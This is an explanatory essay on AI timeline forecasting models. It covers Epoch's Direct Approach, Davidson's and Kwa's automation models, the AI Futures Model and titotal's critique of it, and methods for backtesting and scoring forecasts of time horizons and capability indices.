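In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast based on a scaling law instead of the brain. It uses the Direct Approach, a framework by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. In DeepMind's scaling law, a model's average error L approaches a floor E as the model and its training data grow. A model that reached the floor would write text that nobody could distinguish from human text. For a model above the floor, the gap L − E measures how much evidence each token gives a judge trying to distinguish the model's text from human text.

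An ideal judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs about ln(9)/(L − E) tokens. People are worse at this, so Epoch multiplies by a "slowdown factor" s:

k = s × ln(9)/(L − E).

The 90% figure is illustrative. The next step is to choose a value of k that would matter. Epoch anchored its range to the length of a scientific paper, reasoning that a model whose papers experts can't tell from real ones could probably do science. An internal poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The final step is to find the compute at which the scaling law makes L − E small enough.

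If k is 21,000 tokens, about the middle of Epoch's range, and s is 53, the poll's median, an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens. The gap then has to be about 0.0055, which would take around 10^34 operations under the scaling law.

This compute requirement is extremely sensitive to the polled numbers. Under the scaling law, which came from experiments, reducing the gap tenfold takes about three million times as much compute. The requirement therefore depends heavily on the slowdown factor, which is a guess about how well people spot machine-written text. Epoch's 15th and 85th percentiles for this factor are about 10 and 290, and the corresponding compute requirements differ by nearly ten orders of magnitude. Epoch calls the factor perhaps the most subjective in the model.

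Epoch treats the result as a soft upper bound, because other routes to good reasoning may take less compute than imitating human text. It therefore moves the requirements two sevenths of the way to 10^25 operations, measured in orders of magnitude. It also gives less weight to requirements that existing models had already met without being transformative.

The rest of the model is Cotra's crossing condition with newer inputs. Epoch started from $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and about 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, which gives about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Spending, hardware and algorithms then follow past trends up to limits. For example, a training run can't cost more than a set share of world output, with an 80% interval of about 0.014% to 1.5%. Epoch drew values for all the inputs thousands of times and recorded when each simulation crossed its requirement. The median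 crossing year was 2029 and the 90th percentile was 2084. The long tail makes sense because the rest of the wait can take decades if fast-growing spending hits its limit before effective compute reaches T.

Epoch describes this model as fundamentally extrapolative. It includes more causes than a trend line fitted to benchmark scores, but nothing AI systems do in the model affects how fast its inputs grow.

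### Adding the automation of research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also written at Open Philanthropy, added that effect. It keeps a compute requirement for full automation but lets AI take over tasks gradually before then. Davidson split research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. His central guess was a factor of about 10,000.

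The tasks combine through an equation that economists call a CES production function:

Y = (Σ wᵢ xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Y is total research output, xᵢ is the work done on task i, and wᵢ is the task's weight. ρ sets how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. When ρ is negative, too little work on one task limits total output, however much is done on the others. For example, with two equally weighted tasks and ρ = −1, if AI makes one task ten times as productive, output rises by only 82%, and even infinite productivity on that task can't more than double it. The unautomated work becomes the bottleneck unless people move over to it.

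In Davidson's model, more research output improves software and chips. Both raise effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. The crossing date therefore depends on what happens before the crossing, unlike in Cotra's model or the Direct Approach.

GATE, which Epoch released in 2025, extends the feedback to the whole economy. It applies a similar task equation to economic output, with the share of automated tasks rising with effective compute, and makes investment a decision:

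output = consumption + investment in chips + investment in research + other investment.

The model finds the split in each period that maximizes people's total benefit from consumption over time, counting later benefits for less. If automation is expected to bring large returns, investment rises in advance. A forecaster can therefore use the model to ask how a tax on chips or a drop in expected returns would affect AI progress, which is impossible when spending is assumed to follow its past trend. In its basic form, the model assumes that investors foresee automation correctly, but technology investors have a mixed record of predicting such changes.

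### When feedback speeds progress up

All the models with feedback need an equation for how research becomes progress. Most use a version of one that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for economic growth:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency again, and R is research effort. The constant c depends on the units. The exponent λ says how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β says how much harder further progress becomes as A rises. (Neither has anything to do with the λ and β of the previous section.)

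If research effort stays constant, growth slows. With β = 0.5, the growth rate has halved by the time efficiency has quadrupled. If effort grows at a steady rate n, efficiency settles into steady growth too. The growth rate is constant only when R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so

growth rate of A = λn/β.

Research effort has grown quickly for years, which may explain why straight lines against the calendar have worked.

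Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger. Forecasters often write the first condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 93% as long as the one before. Those times add up to a finite total, so in the equation efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date. In practice some limit outside the equation stops it first. With λ = 0.4 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. Automation would still speed up progress at first, but the speedup would fade.

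Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and about a 60% chance that software progress accelerates after AI fully automates AI research. Any acceleration would come on top of an estimated initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The paper also estimates that efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

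Compute makes the condition harder to meet. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and better software doesn't make more chips. Thomas Kwa includes this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In the notation used here, his research equation is

growth rate of A = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(−β).

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI can do half, the human effort on each of the others doubles. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute. The automated share follows an S-curve:

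f = sigmoid(v(log(C × A) − log E₅₀)).

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises from there. When f is close to 1, 1/(1 − f) grows roughly as (C × A)^v. Better software therefore raises research output with an exponent of αv, and progress speeds up by itself only if αv is greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so software feedback on its own always fades in his model.

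Even so, Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, and efficiency rises at least a thousandfold by 2035 in most of his simulations. Compute and staff keep growing independently of the software feedback loop, and automation adds to them. A forecaster can therefore doubt a self-sustaining software explosion and still forecast very fast progress. Kwa's results differ from Forethought's partly because he ignores the possibility that AI will choose better experiments than people do, while Forethought adjusts for AI becoming smarter over time.

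### Three stages to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model has a much more detailed version of this loop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released the model in December 2025. Eli Lifland was one of its main developers.

The first stage covers coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. A CES equation with ρ = −2 combines the human and AI work on each task into total coding labour, so bottlenecks are strong. Coding labour and compute then combine into experiment throughput:

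X = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × G^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is the compute available for experiments and G is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns. The constant a sets their relative importance, and ρ is only about −0.15 here. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff using 5% of the company's compute.

The second stage adds research taste, which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Taste multiplies throughput:

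growth rate of A = Q × X × A^(−β),

where Q is the average taste of whoever directs the research. The model assumes that a researcher at the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one. AI taste improves with effective compute, and AI systems replace the human researchers they surpass. Q rises slowly while they are replacing only the weakest, then faster. A Superhuman AI Researcher, with the taste of the best human, ends this stage.

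In the third stage, humans no longer limit the loop, which may speed up or slow down. If taste doubles m times for every doubling of effective compute, better taste alone makes each step faster than the last when m is greater than β, which is the earlier condition with m in place of λ. In Lifland's median case, m is about 0.25 and β is about 0.32, so each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes about 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations.

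The model uses the same equations in every stage, and the stages differ only in which part of the loop matters most. A change to an early assumption therefore also affects much later stages. For example, if the Automated Coder arrives ten years later, compute is growing more slowly by then, and the path to superintelligence takes longer.

### From time horizons to a date

Forecasting a date for the Automated Coder also requires an estimate of how much effective compute it needs. Cotra based her estimate of required compute on brains, while the AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons. The model's developers first convert the trend in horizons over time into a trend in horizons as effective compute grows. They then extend that trend to the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need, and read off the effective compute at that point.

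The shape of the curve depends on one number, the doubling difficulty growth factor d. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), explains how it works. If the next doubling of the horizon takes τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the one after takes dτ, then d²τ, and so on. Altogether, n doublings take

τ(1 − d^n)/(1 − d).

When d equals 1, every doubling of the horizon takes the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, so the horizon grows exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute. When d is below 1, each doubling takes fewer orders of magnitude than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite after τ/(1 − d) of them. The developers' median for d is 0.92, which puts that point at 12.5τ orders of magnitude.

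Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. The table gives the effective compute needed to meet two possible requirements, in multiples of τ.

| d | Horizon of 3 working years | Horizon of 130 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.92 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| 1.00 | 12.6 | 18.0 |
| 1.05 | 16.9 | 28.1 |

Raising the requirement from 3 years to 130 adds only about 20% to the compute needed when d is 0.92, compared with 43% when d is 1. A low d therefore brings the date forward and makes it depend much less on the requirement, which helps a forecaster who has little idea what the requirement should be. In Kokotajlo's version, switching from d below 1 to plain exponential growth delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Kwa warns in his note for METR that this one factor could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

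Lifland and Kokotajlo give two arguments for a d below 1. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a curve can reach infinity at a finite level of compute only if it grows faster than exponentially. Second, short tasks depend on specialised knowledge, while very long ones depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. These general skills carry over from one long task to another, so going from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two.

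The first argument shows that growth must eventually speed up if horizons can become infinite. It doesn't show that growth is speeding up now, and Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that it could stay close to exponential until near the end. The available data for short tasks seem to go against them, since Nguyen and Fithian found that the earlier gains were the easier ones. But the argument about skills mainly concerns longer tasks, so these data don't refute it. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, and he thinks the formula is too aggressive at short horizons. The value of 0.92 therefore rests on reasoning about a range where nobody has measured anything.

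### Which numbers come from data

The developers acknowledge that only some of their parameters have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses. In the table, "measured" means someone observed the quantity, "estimated" means forecasters calculated it from related data, and "judged" means they chose a value they found reasonable.

| Parameter | Basis | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
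| Time horizons of existing models | Measured | METR's tests |
| Current doubling time of the horizon | Estimated | A fit to METR's data, which depends on the years included |
| Recent growth in software efficiency | Estimated | Studies of algorithmic progress |
| Increasing difficulty of research (β) | Estimated | Past research effort compared with past gains |
| Speed at which AI taste improves (m) | Estimated | How fast AI has passed through the human range in other skills |
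| Current speed-up from AI coding tools | Estimated | Surveys and trials, which disagree |
| Growth in compute and staff | Estimated, then judged | Projections for the next few years, assumptions after that |
| Doubling difficulty growth factor (d) | Judged | Arguments about infinite horizons and general skills |
| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder | Judged | About 130 years for Lifland, less for Kokotajlo |
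| Substitution between coding tasks | Judged | Intuition about bottlenecks |

The number that most affects the forecast for the first milestone, d, is one of those set by judgment. This is a serious weakness, because a forecaster who picks d to make the resulting curve look plausible has built the conclusion into the model.

Kwa's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa dropped time horizons entirely because he thinks they are too poorly defined at long lengths to pin down d. He started instead from estimates that AI could already do 25 to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. He also ruled out full automation and any superexponential growth of horizons. His median for 99% automation was still 2032, which suggests that a forecast of this kind doesn't need a d below 1.

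This is not independent confirmation, because Kwa describes his parameter values as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". He spent about 15 hours on the project. In his sensitivity analysis, the date depended most on β and on how quickly automation rises with capability. He considers the latter one of the two key uncertainties and suggests measuring it with repeated trials of how much AI speeds up real work.

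Backtesting the model would be better still, but Kwa thinks it is probably not feasible. The main effect in his model is the automation of AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025. Theory is most useful for forecasting unprecedented changes like this one, but nobody can check such forecasts against past data.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The most detailed public argument over a structural forecast is about an earlier model by the same group. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. With it came a model for predicting when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The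 project paid titotal $500 for finding errors.

Much of the critique concerned the shape of the horizon curve. The forecasters gave 40 to 45% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. With their starting doubling time of 4.5 months, such a curve reaches infinity after 45 months, regardless of the current horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median forecast moved only to 2035. In titotal's view, choosing this curve meant assuming the conclusion. Even the model's "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially once the code added the speed-up from AI research assistants.

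Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, they should be slowest for an AI with a nanosecond horizon. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it also means that users have to adjust two seemingly separate inputs together, and they had to know this themselves.

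They still defend superexponential growth, and now think they should have given it a probability above 45%. titotal had objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that people could finish only with infinite time. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that an infinite horizon requires only that an AI can complete every task people can, reliably enough. Their original write-up had raised a different doubt, that even a superhuman AI might fail more than 20% of the time on extremely long tasks, which would keep its 80% horizon finite. Lifland now addresses this with a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times as fast, and so could make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed for one. If they can recognise a success, a 2% chance per attempt is enough to succeed more than 80% of the time.

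The criticism about missing uncertainty was easier to settle. The original simulations varied many inputs but fixed the current horizon at 15 minutes and made each doubling exactly 10% shorter than the last, although that 10% was among the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland added uncertainty about it in an update that appeared while titotal was finishing the critique.

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that it fitted the past badly. The median superexponential curve didn't match METR's data once it included the research speed-up. The speed-up itself came out at about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI tools had been slowing research down, although one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3 to 30%.

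The cause was a bug. The model assumed that AI multiplied research speed by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between, the code used the geometric mean, 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. The published model therefore overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Correcting this alone delayed the median by about nine months.

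After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted past horizons much better and the exponential one fitted them worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that they were lucky, because they hadn't checked the fit to past data before publication. They also warn against relying too heavily on such checks, since METR's early figures come from a different set of very short tasks. They are right that a good fit wouldn't have proved the model, but the bad fit exposed a real error that a check before publication would have caught.

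Some other complaints were about how the group had presented its work. A second version of the model was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the fit had informed those dates and agreed to make this clearer. He also agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not represent the model's typical results.

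The more basic disagreement was about what justifies a model. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the 11 models in METR's data. Both matched the past almost perfectly, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal argued that with so little data, adding parameters makes a forecast worse unless strong evidence supports them, and that people shouldn't base life decisions on the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit, but replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone" and that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to start law school.

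I find this reply convincing as a reason to build such models, less so as a reason to trust their dates.

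## How forecasts are tested on data they have not seen

Accurate predictions of data the forecaster had not used would be a better reason to trust a model's forecast dates than a good fit to past data. A good fit is weak evidence because the forecaster has already seen the data. Someone who tries ten curves and keeps the best will get a good fit, whether or not that curve matches later data.

A fit with a very high R² can still have large errors. METR's straight-line fit to log horizons has an R² of about 0.98, but the horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* run from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a range of nearly 12 doublings. If the models were spread evenly over that range, the typical error would still be about half a doubling, or 40%, even on the models used for the fit. A high R² also can't rule out a change in the trend next year.

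METR's researchers fit a two-parameter line to data from 12 frontier models. They did not use a more complex model because they expected that extra parameters would lead to overfitting rather than better predictions.

### From a holdout to a published forecast

An out-of-sample test scores a model on data that played no part in fitting or choosing it. The simplest version is a fixed holdout, in which the forecaster sets some data aside, fits the model to the rest and checks its predictions once. Ho and colleagues tested their formula for converting ECI scores into time horizons this way, fitting it to a random sample of about 60% of the AI models that METR had tested and checking it on the others. A random split suits a conversion formula, but it is too easy a test for a forecast because most of the held-out AI models lie between ones used in the fit.

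Forecasters therefore split their data by date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits METR's trend to frontier models released before the agents' breakthrough and compares the fitted line with later models. According to the paper, this check cannot validate the trend's future path. Like METR, the paper excludes models with time horizons above 16 hours from its fits. Excluding them from the comparison as well would make a trend that was too slow look more accurate, since they are the models most likely to have exceeded it.

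A forecast can also be tested on data from before the period it was fitted to. METR first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 and got wide error bars. It then wrote 66 very short tasks, without looking at how AI models did on them, so that it could test GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well. The doubling time since 2019 was 207 days, compared with 172 days on the original tasks with models from 2023 to 2025, a difference within the margin of error. This is decent support for the long-run trend, because nobody could have tuned the tasks to produce it, but it can't show that progress in 2026 will resemble progress in 2019.

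The result of a single holdout depends on where the split falls. Expanding-window validation repeats the test from many starting points, as Pimpale and colleagues did from three. After each round of predictions, say for the next six months, the forecaster adds one release to the data and refits the model. The typical error over all the predictions is

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ,ᵢ)²],

where yⱼ is the actual score of model j, ŷⱼ,ᵢ is the prediction for it from the fit that stops at model i, and N is the number of predictions. The windows overlap, so one surprising release counts as an error in every window that ends shortly before it. Twenty windows are worth much less than twenty independent tests.

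Expanding windows usually use today's version of old data, which a forecaster at the time didn't have. Statistical offices revise GDP figures for years, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps the old versions so that researchers can test forecasts on the data then available. AI measurements change too. A comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, posted in spring 2025, gives o3 a horizon of about an hour and a half, while the revised METR paper gives 110 minutes. The difference is about 0.3 doublings, or two months of progress at the seven-month rate.

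Backtesting the ECI requires even more care because Epoch estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so results on a 2025 benchmark can change the score of a 2023 model. A strict backtest would have to recompute the whole index using only the results available by the chosen cutoff date.

A backtest cannot remove the forecaster's knowledge of what happened, and this knowledge affects which curves seem worth trying. Only a forecast published before the outcome avoids this problem, and it must be specific enough to score. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the frontier to a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, which they translate into a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30). Their conversion formula turns 4.4 into roughly 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours, and neither matches the 17 weeks they report. Anyone scoring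 the forecast in 2028 should probably use the capability figure.

### Turning errors into scores

For a quantity that grows exponentially, errors on the raw scale are misleading. Predicting 2 minutes for a 4-minute horizon adds 4 to the sum of squared errors. Predicting 160 minutes for a 320-minute horizon adds 25,600, so the newest models decide the contest almost alone. Logarithms to base 2 turn each error into a number of doublings:

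e = log₂(predicted/actual).

A prediction of half the true value now has an error of −1 at any horizon, and the RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. The ECI doesn't need this step because it already rises roughly in a straight line.

RMSE doesn't measure how confident the forecaster was. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, and 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes. Intervals should also be judged by their width, because a forecaster could reach 80% coverage by making four of every five intervals far too wide and letting the fifth miss. METR's 80% interval for the arrival of a one-month horizon is only about two years wide, but it excludes changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. The researchers think these account for most of their uncertainty, so intervals like this will probably miss more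 than one time in five.

A proper scoring rule combines accuracy and confidence in one number, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. The absolute error |p − y| would reward exaggeration, because the same person would expect 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. Another proper rule is the log score, −ln p, where p is the probability given to what happened. For a forecast of a continuous quantity, p is the forecast's probability density at the actual value.

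Nguyen and Fithian applied the Brier and log scores to METR's data, along with versions of a simpler score that isolate errors around success rates of 50% and 80%. They combined each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, and their two new models of how success depends on task length beat METR-style curves on all 12 resulting measures. They held out whole families of similar tasks, because a curve fitted to a 3-by-3 crossword task has already used data close to the 5-by-5 version. Their test therefore covers predictions of how known AI models perform on new tasks, and predictions about future AI models would need a different test.

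A score needs a comparison. A common choice is the skill score,

1 − MSE of the model/MSE of the baseline,

where MSE is the mean squared error. Weather forecasters often use "tomorrow will be like today" as a baseline. For AI capability, assuming no change is too easy to beat, and a straight line against the release date is a more serious opponent. A structural model that can't beat this line may still be useful for policy questions, but its causes haven't improved its forecasts.

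One model may also beat another by luck. In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test for this. For each forecast t, subtract one model's squared error from the other's to get dₜ. Then

DM = d̄/√[(γ₀ + 2 Σₖ γₖ)/n],

where d̄ is the average of the n differences, γ₀ is their variance, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. For forecasts h steps ahead, the sum runs from k = 1 to h − 1. The covariances are there because forecasts several steps ahead share the same surprises. If the two models are equally accurate and n is large, DM falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

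Suppose five one-step forecasts give differences of 0.9, 0.4, −0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. Their average is 0.4 and the DM statistic is 2.3, which looks significant. A small-sample correction that David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold published in 1997 reduces the statistic to 2.1 and raises the threshold to 2.8, so the result is no longer significant.

The test is hard to apply to AI data because AI companies release models at irregular intervals, so "one step ahead" lacks the clear meaning it has for quarterly GDP. The test's usual thresholds can also fail when one forecasting model contains the other as a special case, as a quadratic contains a straight line.

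### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR now puts its 50% time horizon at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later, on 24 November, and METR measured it at 320 minutes. A forecaster who started from the older model and assumed a doubling time of T days would have predicted

60 × 2^(273/T) minutes.

| Assumed doubling time | Prediction (minutes) | Error (doublings) |
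|---|---|---|
| No growth | 60 | −2.42 |
| 7 months | 146 | −1.13 |
| 143 days | 225 | −0.51 |
| 4 months | 284 | −0.17 |
| 3 months | 477 | +0.57 |

The four-month rate comes much closer than the seven-month rate, but METR didn't forecast it in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the results, gives a doubling time of about seven months. It adds that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data would move the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier, and that recent trends might predict the future better than older ones.

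Ho and colleagues credit METR's paper with identifying a possible drop in doubling time from seven months to four. The closest figure in the revised paper's discussion is 143 days, for models from 2024. On a narrower set of tasks, the doubling time for that year's models was about three months. METR's researchers had low confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven frontier models.

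METR was also less committed to a seven-month doubling time than people tend to remember, saying it was fairly confident of one to four doublings a year. Over 273 days, that gives a range of 101 to 477 minutes, which includes the actual 320. The revised paper's 95% interval for the long-run doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives only 132 to 188 minutes. The actual result is well outside that range, but the interval covers only uncertainty about the average slope. An interval for one new model would also have to include the scatter of individual models around the line and the error in measuring them.

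The comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* predicted a faster rate before the outcome was known. It guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which companies can use for reinforcement learning, and every seven months on more realistic ones. The faster range gives a horizon of 284 to 477 minutes, which was a good forecast of Opus 4.5's result on METR's tasks. That result can't show whether the guess about more realistic tasks was right.

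The log score depends on the stated uncertainty as well as the central forecast. Suppose a forecaster used the seven-month rate with a normal distribution around it, on the log scale. With a standard deviation of half a doubling, the forecast scores 2.8. With a standard deviation of a full doubling, the score improves to 1.6, because the wider distribution gives a large miss more probability. The four-month rate scores 0.3 with the narrow distribution and 0.9 with the wide one.

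One data point is weak evidence, and measurement error alone could change the result. The comment from spring 2025 gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 54 minutes, not 60. Starting from 54 lowers every prediction in the table by 0.15 doublings, which is nearly the four-month rate's entire error. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were 20% lower, at 256 minutes, the four-month forecast would be too high by about as much as it is now too low.

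The choice of these two models is also open to question, because both come from one company and one of them was its strongest release in months. A doubling every 3.7 months fits the pair exactly, but choosing that rate after seeing the results would be fitting the data rather than forecasting it. A long series of such comparisons would be more informative, though how long it has to be is a separate problem.

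### Epoch's contest between eight curves

The most systematic comparison so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch built from results on individual questions in several maths benchmarks;
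- a similar index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each. In the table, y is the capability score, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants to estimate.

| Curve | Equation or rule |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
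| Piecewise line | A straight line, or two joined at a break if BIC prefers that |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

The horizons are expressed as logarithms, so the straight line represents exponential growth in the horizon, and the exponential curve represents much faster growth.

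The researchers used expanding windows. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for maths and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that each curve had at least four or five points. They measured the RMSE for the next release and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They chose six months as the main horizon in advance, as a compromise between forecasting meaningfully far ahead and the short span of the data. Choosing in advance matters because a favourite curve will often have the lowest error at one of the five horizons.

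They also prepared the data in four ways. The standard version keeps only models that beat all earlier ones. Another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turn the records into daily values, one by holding the best score flat until the next record and the other by drawing a line between records. This last version avoids mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

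Epoch checked whether the winning curve's rank depended on a few data points by removing each observation in turn and ranking the curves again. For the daily data, it removed blocks covering a tenth of the series. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns among the best performers. Epoch describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test. It shows how easily the ranking changes when data are removed, but not whether all the curves would fail to predict the next unexpected change.

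Fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also performed well on each measure, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate.

On WeirdML, the straight line performed best, with no sign of acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of work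 may not have sped up.

The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for the split. By April 2026 it was widely known that reasoning models had arrived in late 2024 and that progress had been fast since then, and Epoch's list of candidates included a curve that changes at that point. Expanding windows keep later data out of the estimated constants, but hindsight can still affect which curves are tested. In June 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and few people would have thought of sorting models this way. Epoch doesn't explain how it scored the split in those early windows. The piecewise line is a fairer candidate because a forecaster could have written down its rule for finding a break years earlier.

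The label "reasoning" may not even mark the cause. Epoch notes that developers began to use more inference compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. When Ho and colleagues let the data place a single break in the ECI trend, it fell in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. (In simulated histories without any acceleration, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so the exact month deserves little weight.)

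All eight curves have been on record since April 2026. Scoring them only on models released after that date would be a much cleaner comparison, provided Epoch used the constants it had estimated by then.

### A backtest from a bad starting date

Ho and colleagues also ran a simpler backtest. They fitted a straight line to the frontier's ECI scores up to the start of September 2024, extended it, and compared it with the scores from the following year. The line was slightly too low. Every model that raised the frontier in the test period was a reasoning model, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

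The researchers chose the date because it coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, and they call it "in some sense maximally pessimistic". A backtest from a deliberately difficult date is more convincing than one from a date that suits the method, and a slight miss is a respectable result for a model whose only input is time.

This result has two caveats. The scores probably come from the full 2025 fit, which used later benchmarks to help estimate earlier models' scores, so a forecaster in September 2024 would have had a somewhat different trend line. Also, a small error on the ECI can correspond to a large error on another measure. By the paper's conversion formula, an error of 0.2 units, about four months of progress, changes the time horizon by a factor of two.

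### Testing a model whose main event hasn't happened

Structural models can't be tested as fully in this way. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model give dates for the arrival of an Automated Coder and the automation of 99% of AI research. Neither has happened yet, so nobody can compute the error in those dates.

Forecasters can score a model on the quantities it predicts along the way to its final milestone. A model that puts the Automated Coder in 2030 also implies a path for training compute, algorithmic efficiency, time horizons and the share of research that AI does in 2027. Forecasters can publish those paths with intervals, and others can check them every few months. titotal did this kind of check for a past year and found that the *AI 2027* code implied a research speed-up of 0.6 in 2022.

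The scorer can run such a test with the model's own forecast of compute, which tests the whole model at once. Alternatively, the scorer can wait, put in the compute that developers actually used, and see whether the model then gives the right horizon. Economists call this an ex post forecast. If the model gives the wrong horizon with its own compute forecast but the right one with the real figures, its equation for capability may be sound and its compute forecast wrong.

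Scoring only the final output can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts that compute will grow fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, but compute grows threefold and efficiency fourfold. Effective compute grows twelvefold either way, so the horizon forecast is correct even though both inputs are wrong. The errors will show up later, when growth in compute slows but growth in efficiency doesn't.

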